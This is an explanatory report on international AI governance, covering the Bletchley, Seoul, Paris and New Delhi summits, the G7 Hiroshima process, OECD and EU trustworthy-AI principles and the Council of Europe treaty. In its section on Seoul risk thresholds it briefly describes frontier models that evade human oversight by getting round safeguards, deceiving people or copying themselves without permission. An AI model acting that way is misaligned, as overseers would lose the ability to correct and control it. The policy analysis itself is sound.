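# AI Summits, the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and International Standards for Trustworthy AI

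## What are the AI summits, the G7 process and AI standards, and how did they begin?

Since 2023, governments have pursued common rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by three main routes. The first is a series of summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The second route is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part) began in May 2023. It has produced guiding principles, a code of conduct and a questionnaire that companies use to report on their own conduct. The third and oldest route is technical standards, which expert committees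 write in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These two bodies set up a joint AI committee in 2017.

None of these routes makes law by itself, but their texts differ considerably in whom they bind and what happens to those who ignore them.

### Treaties, declarations, codes and standards

Only a treaty creates a legal duty by its own force. States negotiate it, and it binds those that ratify it, meaning that they formally consent to it, usually after signing. A state that breaks a treaty it has ratified violates international law and has to answer to the other parties. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first binding treaty of this kind. The convention opened for signature on 5 September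 2024. It includes a follow-up mechanism to oversee how the parties carry it out (Council of Europe, 2024).

The convention also shows how slow this route is. The Council of Europe says preparatory work began in 2019. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by Council of Europe member states, as Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* reported. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three, and the treaty binds nobody yet. Once in force, it will apply to companies only through the parties that ratify it, and they have some choice in how to do this. Norway has declared that it will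 apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

A declaration is a much weaker commitment. Governments draft it among themselves and endorse it politically, but it creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks little beyond criticism. This also makes it easy to join, and New Zealand signed up to the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. A recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, is slightly stronger. In the legal notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD explains that its Recommendations, unlike its Decisions, do not bind members but carry an expectation that governments "will do their best to implement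 them". The OECD also periodically reviews whether they have.

Companies take part through voluntary commitments and codes of conduct, which differ in who makes the promise. In a voluntary commitment, named companies make the promise publicly. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, did so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The text sets no penalty for failure and lets companies change how they meet their promises if they explain the change publicly.

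Governments write a code of conduct and invite any organisation in the field to follow it. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), summarises the eleven voluntary actions that make up the G7's Hiroshima code. CAIDP is a campaign group that takes part in the process as a civil society partner but has urged G7 leaders to turn these principles into enforceable law.

Technical standards are written by experts, many of them from industry, who agree in a standards body on requirements, methods or vocabulary. Using them is voluntary. A firm that claims to meet a standard but does not may lose a certificate or a customer, but it faces legal consequences only where a law or a contract refers to the standard. The OECD also calls its Recommendation "the first intergovernmental standard on AI", which causes some confusion because the text is a set of principles, with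 no test that a product could pass or fail. The Recommendation asks governments to promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, and the companies at Seoul promised to take international standards into account.

A single meeting can produce several of these instruments. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration with an annex, and ministers agreed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The company commitments were in another document with different signatories, so "what Seoul agreed" can refer to commitments by governments or by companies.

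### Frontier AI and trustworthy AI

Two terms recur in nearly all of these texts. The first, "frontier AI", means roughly the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes relevant narrow AI, meaning specialised systems, with comparably harmful capabilities. The companies at Seoul left out narrow AI and wrote "models or systems" rather than just "models". Their wording almost exactly matches the definition that the law firm Pinsent Masons attributed to the British government at the time of Bletchley. A specialised protein-design tool that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen would plausibly fall inside the governments'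 definition but outside the companies'.

Neither definition contains a number, such as an amount of computing power, or names anyone to decide which models qualify. "Today's most advanced models" is ambiguous. It could mean models as advanced as those of November 2023, in which case the class grows every year until it includes ordinary products. The more sensible reading is the most advanced models at any given time, which keeps the class small but lets a model drop out of it without becoming any safer. The G7 wrote about "advanced AI systems" instead.

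The term "trustworthy AI" is older, and different organisations define it differently. An expert group that the European Commission had set up in 2018 presented the best-known European definition on 8 April 2019, according to Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements for it. The OECD adopted its five principles six weeks later.

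| EU expert group's requirement (2019) | Place in the OECD principles (2024 text) | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Part of the principle on rule of law, human rights and democratic values | The EU group makes it a requirement of its own; the OECD treats it as a safeguard for rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | The EU group asks for accuracy and reproducibility; the OECD for means to override, repair or retire a harmful system |
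| Privacy and data governance | Privacy is part of the human rights principle | The EU group adds the quality and integrity of data |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | The OECD adds information that lets people challenge an output |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Divided between the human rights and inclusive growth principles | The EU group adds access for people with disabilities |
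| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | The OECD adds economic growth; the EU group adds future generations and other living beings |
| Accountability | Accountability | The EU group stresses audits and redress; the OECD traceability and risk management |

The OECD and European lists mostly overlap, but the OECD's goes further on a few matters. It includes labour rights and intellectual property, and since 2024 the OECD has also asked developers to address misinformation that AI amplifies. A text generator that works reliably but floods an election with persuasive falsehoods would conflict with an explicit item on the OECD list. Under the European list, one would have to argue that it conflicts with the general heading of societal well-being.

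The lists also have different audiences. The European group wrote for people who build and deploy systems, and after a trial in 2019 it turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist, published in July 2020. The OECD wrote for governments as well, and half of its Recommendation concerns national policy, including research funding, skills and international co-operation. Its preamble describes trustworthiness as something firms might compete on. Neither list includes a way to measure trustworthiness, so a company can call a product trustworthy under either with little evidence. This is one reason governments keep turning to technical standards.

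### Before 2023

International work on AI began before the summits. The OECD had studied AI since 2016. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which came to include more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and on 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

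In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. "Welcomed" is weak wording, even by diplomatic standards, but it gave the principles standing beyond the OECD's members, because the G20 includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, none of which belongs to the OECD.

France and Canada had meanwhile proposed an international panel on AI in December 2018. The idea became the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the EU launched in June 2020. It brought experts together in working groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. The partnership and the OECD had overlapping members and similar tasks, and in July 2024 they merged their AI work at the OECD under the partnership's name.

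UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, had the widest membership. Its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding either, but it is blunter than the OECD's text in places, for example in opposing the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, had no part in the vote because it had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not return until 2023.

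### Why governments opened new processes in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot's success set off what The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) called a gold rush, with firms around the world putting billions of dollars into models that generate text, pictures, audio and video. Critics and governments warned of fake news and "deepfakes" of politicians, and many called for international standards. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released the stronger model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months.

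Existing bodies could in principle have taken on this work. The Bletchley declaration, which is about two pages long, refers to "existing" fora five times but also provides for more summits. Governments most likely created the new processes for a combination of reasons: speed, subject, membership and some national ambition.

The G7 seems to have moved faster than the OECD and the Council of Europe. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and issued its principles and code on 30 October, about five months later. The OECD took a year to produce its original Recommendation after deciding to form an expert group, and it did not fully revise the Recommendation for generative AI until May 2024. The Council of Europe was already four years into its treaty work in 2023.

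The older texts were also poorly suited to the new concern. The OECD had to amend its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that the definition covered systems that generate content. It added provisions on deliberate misuse and on shutting down systems that behave dangerously in its 2024 revision. The governments at Bletchley were concerned specifically with models whose abilities even their makers did not fully understand and which might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", rather than with trustworthy AI in general.

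The G7 is small and like-minded, which helps to explain how it agreed a code so quickly. The British wanted a larger group that included China. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 12 did not belong to the OECD, among them China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Non-members can adhere to the OECD's Recommendation, but that does not give them a part in negotiating it. Ambition also played a part, since the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had made AI one of his government's priorities, and hosting the first summit let Britain choose the subject and the guests.

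The new processes drew on the older bodies more than they replaced them. For example, the G7 asked the OECD to build a framework for companies to report how they applied the G7's code. The framework opened in February 2025.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2019 | The European Commission's expert group presents its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts its Recommendation on AI |
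| June 2019 | G20 leaders welcome the G20 AI Principles at Osaka |
| June 2020 | Fourteen countries and the EU launch the Global Partnership on AI |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders issue the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
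| 8 November 2023 | The OECD revises its definition of an AI system |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI |
| 3 May 2024 | The OECD revises its Recommendation |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| July 2024 | The Global Partnership on AI merges its work with the OECD's |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature |
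| 7 February 2025 | The OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting framework |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit (planned) |

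## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Six days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) explained in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* why Britain had called it. He said that the only people testing the safety of the newest models were the companies that built them, and that those companies had reasons to race one another. He also said that governments had no shared understanding of the risks, and he doubted that they could act together without one. He did not want to regulate yet, because he could not see how to write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understood. Instead he announced a state body, the AI Safety Institute, to test new models. He was also fairly open about the commercial motive, saying he expected leadership in safe AI to bring Britain jobs and investment.

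UK officials kept the Bletchley Park agenda narrow. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), identified two kinds of risk from frontier AI, which were misuse, such as a model that helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with human values and intentions. Officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and to international processes already under way. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records UK officials making a similar case for the summit as a forum alongside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, for a conversation those bodies were not having. The narrow agenda also suited a small meeting. Officials planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 came.

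### The guest list

The invitation to China caused the loudest argument. An opinion piece in China Daily (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, claimed that Britain had at first meant to invite only "like-minded" governments. The Independent reported that James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, announced the invitation in September and said that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Iain Duncan Smith, another senior Conservative, thought that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak". Sunak answered that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

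The organisers settled on a compromise in which China would attend the first day and the second day would include sessions for like-minded countries. But China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the group photograph. Reuters reported this in a story reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2023) in *China took part in leaders AI meeting*. The ministry would not say why China had stayed out of that day's agreement on testing models, and British officials would not discuss individual countries.

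Other critics objected to who was missing. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) summarised an open letter to Sunak, in which more than 100 civil society organisations complained that a few corporations were shaping the rules while the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that the summit would appeal only to a narrow set of countries, and that China was already talking to developing countries about AI.

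These complaints have some merit, though the final list included 12 countries from outside the OECD and was less narrow than Lehuedé expected. The government also held four official events beforehand with British institutions such as the Royal Society, and promised to use the results in its planning. These events let outsiders submit views, but did not give the trade unions and campaigners who signed the letter a role in drafting.

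### The Bletchley Declaration

The 28 countries and the EU agreed the declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. The text, published by the UK government, begins with the risks of AI already used in housing, jobs, schools and courts. It lists fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight, among other issues, adds the danger of deceptive content, and calls all of these "critically important". Most of the remaining text concerns frontier AI. The signatories were worried about deliberate misuse and about developers losing control of models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models that could amplify disinformation.

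They then set a two-part agenda. Governments would identify the safety risks they had in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They would also build "respective risk-based policies", supported by more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and more expertise inside government. "Respective" meant that each country would write its own policies, and the signatories twice acknowledged that these might differ with national circumstances and laws. This probably made it possible for China, the EU and the United States to sign the same text, since none of them had to change its domestic rules.

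The declaration is almost as lenient toward companies. Governments said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

The Bletchley Declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build and no level of risk at which development should stop. It creates no body to check on progress, and the only future date it gives is 2024, for another meeting. It also does not mention military AI, copyright or the open release of models.

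Participants raised bolder ideas in the sessions, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists those they agreed to take up at later summits. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models during training, set standards for how often a system may fail, or require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants also debated openly released models, which might spread dangerous capabilities but also let outside researchers study safety. None of these ideas was in the declaration, and the summary is the chair's own account, so it does not show how much support each idea had.

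### Testing models before release

On the second day, a smaller group reached a more concrete agreement. Leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU met companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

British officials described the result in strong terms, writing in their summary that participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies.

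The agreed text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should take place before and after release and cover dangers to national security and public safety, as well as serious harm to society. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with countries where a developer will release the model, if they could do so safely. The chair's summary adds that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

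The statement did not entitle government testers to see a model before launch, nor did it oblige a company to delay the launch if testers found a danger, such as the model giving real help to somebody making a pathogen. The arrangement depended on goodwill. It also gave the leading role to the countries where companies develop the models, and most of the companies present were American. Still, it was a real change from a few months earlier, when companies alone had decided what to test. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day and asked it to have an evaluation process ready in time for the models due in 2024.

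### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. At Bletchley they had planned it as a "mini virtual summit", but it produced three government texts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has republished all three.

Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. They named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as interdependent goals, and called for national AI rules that can work together even where they differ. They also backed the G7's Hiroshima code and noted the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The declaration is broad and contains few plans that anyone could later check.

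The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the declaration, deals only with the science of AI safety. The same leaders said they would try to make their testing methods compatible. Possible steps included sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. The leaders also said they aimed to form an international network, which became the network of AI safety institutes.

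Ministers from a larger group agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May, which addresses the same three goals in more detail. Its sections on innovation and inclusivity cover small firms' access to AI resources, energy use, low-power chips, retraining and help for developing countries. Its safety section contains the most specific promise of either summit, a plan to define when the risk from a model becomes severe.

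| Text | Who agreed it | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed |
| Safety testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Absent from the list |
| Support for a scientific report, 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Agreed |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | Absent from the list |
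| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | At the meeting, but absent from the list |

The leaders' group at Seoul had the same members as the group that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley. The ministers' group was similar to the larger Bletchley group, but without Brazil, China and Ireland, and with Mexico and New Zealand added.

Sources disagree about what China signed at Seoul. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) reports that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". However, the official list of ministers does not include China, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meetings without joining the agreement. Japan's government also listed China among those present. Judging by the official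 texts, China still took part in the talks at Seoul but signed less than it had at Bletchley.

### The plan for shared risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer has to act, such as by adding safeguards or stopping. The ministers at Seoul wanted to identify the points at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Evaluators would therefore assess what a model could do with its protections removed. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents could still exceed the threshold if it would give expert instructions once somebody bypassed the refusal.

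One of the ministers' two main examples was a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers also listed factors evaluators might weigh, including a model's limitations, the strength of its safeguards, the setting in which people use it and how many people it reaches. Surprisingly, the examples leave out cyber attacks, which had been prominent at Bletchley.

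These examples are a reasonable start, but they are too imprecise to serve as thresholds. Ministers did not say how much assistance is meaningful, whether the person receiving it is a novice or a trained chemist, or whether to compare the model with a search engine or with no help. Any of these gaps could lead two honest evaluators to disagree about the same model. A usable threshold would also need an agreed test and an agreed consequence for a model that crosses it.

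The promise was cautious. Ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. They could have met that ambition with a discussion paper, without adopting any thresholds. It is unclear whether they finished the proposals, and the Paris summit's statement contains no thresholds.

Companies have meanwhile written their own thresholds, which have proved easy to change. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems approached specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Thresholds agreed between governments would not necessarily have prevented this, because they too could have been voluntary. But companies would have had to give governments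 some explanation for changing them, instead of quietly revising their own documents.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific part of the Bletchley agenda has lasted better. Sunak had proposed a global expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to publish a report on the state of AI science. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support such a report, and the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) explains how it would work.

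Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, to chair the scientific report on frontier AI. He leads the academics and other experts who write it. Governments and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on the writers' work. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat. The writers review existing research instead of doing new experiments. They describe what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, and point out where more research is needed.

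The report is not allowed to recommend policies or regulations. It can state that a safeguard often fails against determined users, for instance, but it cannot recommend that governments ban models without a better one. This makes the report easier for governments with opposing policies to support, but a minister can also accept every finding without acting on any of them.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Seoul summit, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The first full edition, with 96 expert contributors, followed on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit. In October 2025 the writers issued a shorter update on models that reason in steps, because a yearly report was falling behind. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly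 before the New Delhi summit. It had more than 100 authors and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* (2026).

On some disputed questions, the report gives a range instead of a verdict. The 2025 edition, for instance, says future AI progress could be anywhere from slow to extremely rapid. This reports the disagreement honestly, but so wide a range gives little help to an official who has to plan for one outcome. The 2025 edition also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may impose useless measures if they act before the evidence is clear, but may act too late if they wait.

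The United States backed the first edition of the report but not the 2026 edition. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, in the newsletter equitablefutures (2026), Bengio told TIME that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The newsletter attributes this to a general American retreat from international co-operation, which is plausible, but TIME could not establish whether the United States objected to the report's content.

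Bengio called the refusal largely symbolic, and he seems right about the procedure. Governments only advise on the AI report, so the United States could not block it. In the IPCC, on which the report was modelled, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, so a determined government can hold up the wording. But the AI report was meant to build a shared understanding, and the refusal came from the country where most of the leading developers are based. Bengio himself said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

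### Speculative and present harms

Many critics thought the early summits focused on the wrong things. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, the open letter to Sunak described Bletchley as "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. Kate Bell of the TUC, the British trade union federation, said that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, and that working people had no say in it.

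Some critics suspected that the focus on frontier AI served the industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" a moving target that left existing models outside regulation. He worried that companies could accept rules for the next model while selling the current one without any.

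The organisers did not deny the other harms, but replied that existing international processes and national governments could deal with them better. The chair's summary records the view that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are "not mutually exclusive". Many participants wanted to tackle both with equal urgency. Sunak had told the new institute to examine social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks.

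This reply is partly convincing, because two days would not have been enough to negotiate on employment, discrimination and pathogens together. But it does not address the complaint about who influenced the agenda. Frontier developers attended the leaders' session on testing, while the communities that the letter described had no comparable role. The division of labour also assumed that the other forums would produce results, and most of their texts were as voluntary as the Bletchley Declaration.

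The word "speculative" was fairer in 2023 than it was later. Bengio told TIME in 2026 that opinion and theory had driven the debate when governments commissioned the first report, and that "a much more mature discussion" was now beginning. His account partly supports the critics' point about the evidence at the time, but it also supports the decision to commission research at Bletchley, since the participants could not have settled the argument with what they knew then. By Seoul, governments had given more space to energy use, skills and developing countries, though their most specific plan still concerned weapons and models that evade control.

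## Why did the agenda change in Paris and New Delhi?

The AI summits have no charter and no permanent secretariat, so the host largely decides each summit's agenda. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Neither country had much reason to repeat the British agenda, because both wanted investment in their own AI industries. India also wanted countries that use AI but do not build frontier models to benefit more.

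The other big change was Donald Trump's return to office three weeks before the Paris summit. His administration was much more hostile to international AI rules than Biden's had been. The hosts' interests explain most of the subjects that the later summits added, but the American position probably explains more of what disappeared between Paris and New Delhi.

### The French agenda

According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), France built its summit around five themes: public interest AI, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and international AI governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of one theme. "Public interest AI" means data, models and tools that serve needs the market may neglect, such as speech recognition for a language with few paying customers.

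The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Its signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable and steer its effects on jobs. They also called for a "global reflection" on AI governance covering human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property, among other topics. They backed two United Nations projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. According to a note in the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses of AI.

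The signatories said very little about frontier risks. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the risk thresholds planned at Seoul.

France put more effort into launching initiatives. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported that founding members set up a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to connect public and private projects. Its funding arm, Current AI, began with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. France and two UN agencies started a Coalition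 for Sustainable AI, a group of governments and companies concerned about the technology's environmental impact.

The commercial announcements were far larger. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, more than 250 times Current AI's starting money, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The comparison with Current AI is inexact because most of the €109 billion was private money for data centres that investors expected to be profitable. Still, the difference in scale suggests that what the hosts most wanted from the event was investment.

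### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, for largely different reasons.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and criticised European rules in particular. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* also connects the American refusal to a fear that regulation would slow innovation.

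This is an odd reason to reject the Paris statement, which imposed no regulations. The Americans more likely disliked its direction. It promoted "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI, gave the UN a role in governance and warned of market concentration when most of the leading companies were American. This is an inference, because Vance did not single out any passage of the statement in his speech.

A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security. The complaint fits the text fairly well, since the signatories wanted better co-ordination without saying who would do it, and did not mention national security. Taken at face value, Britain's concern that governments had agreed too little was different from the American fear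 that they would do too much.

### New Delhi's seven pillars

India organised its declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, and attached at least one voluntary project to each. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text and the list of endorsers.

| Pillar | Voluntary project | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
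| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | A platform for copying and expanding uses of AI that have worked elsewhere |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research institutions and pooled research capacity |
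| Access for social empowerment | A platform with no name yet | Exchange of knowledge on using AI for social purposes |
| Human capital | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Help in preparing workers and officials for AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | AI systems that use less energy and infrastructure that withstands disruption |

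Some of these platforms could be useful. A small country's health regulator might take a benchmark from the Trusted AI Commons instead of designing its own test for a diagnostic tool. A farming app that works in Kenya might reach Nepal through the Impact Commons. But somebody has to run and fund the platforms and contribute material, and the declaration does not assign any of these jobs.

Governments did not clearly endorse most of the projects. They "take note of" the charter, the Impact Commons, the science network and the playbooks, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages.

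The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its pillar on secure AI comes closest to these subjects, with a remark that a better understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but none of these dangers appears in the text.

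### An early draft and a growing list

Officials had settled nearly all the wording before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a version that the Council's secretariat sent to EU governments on 10 February, six days before the event opened. It leaves the number of countries blank and uses the letters A, B and C in place of their names. The rest is nearly identical to the final declaration. India later corrected slips such as "complimentarily", but the commitments stayed the same.

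A second copy, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), circulated on 13 February with the same wording. The 10 February version was already labelled "revised", so any bargaining over substance must have happened before then. The leaders in New Delhi had only to decide whether to endorse the declaration.

The list of signatories took longer to settle than the text, so published counts differ. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME. India's government then delayed the release by a day to collect more, Free Malaysia Today reported.

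When India published the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU but left out the other organisation, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The Indian foreign ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries and the two organisations.

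### How the United States, Britain and China could all endorse it

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States was still among the declaration's endorsers when India announced them the next day. Endorsing it was consistent with Kratsios's position because the declaration contains no global governance provisions. It omits the Paris statement's passages on human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN. It praises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", wording that MeriTalk found close to the Trump administration's own positions.

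Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reasonably concludes that Washington may accept voluntary co-operation while opposing formal international structures. The American delegation also had a commercial interest. Brookings describes how it offered American chips, cloud services and models as a way for other countries to build "sovereign" AI. A declaration that calls for affordable access to AI resources helps the United States, whose companies supply most of them.

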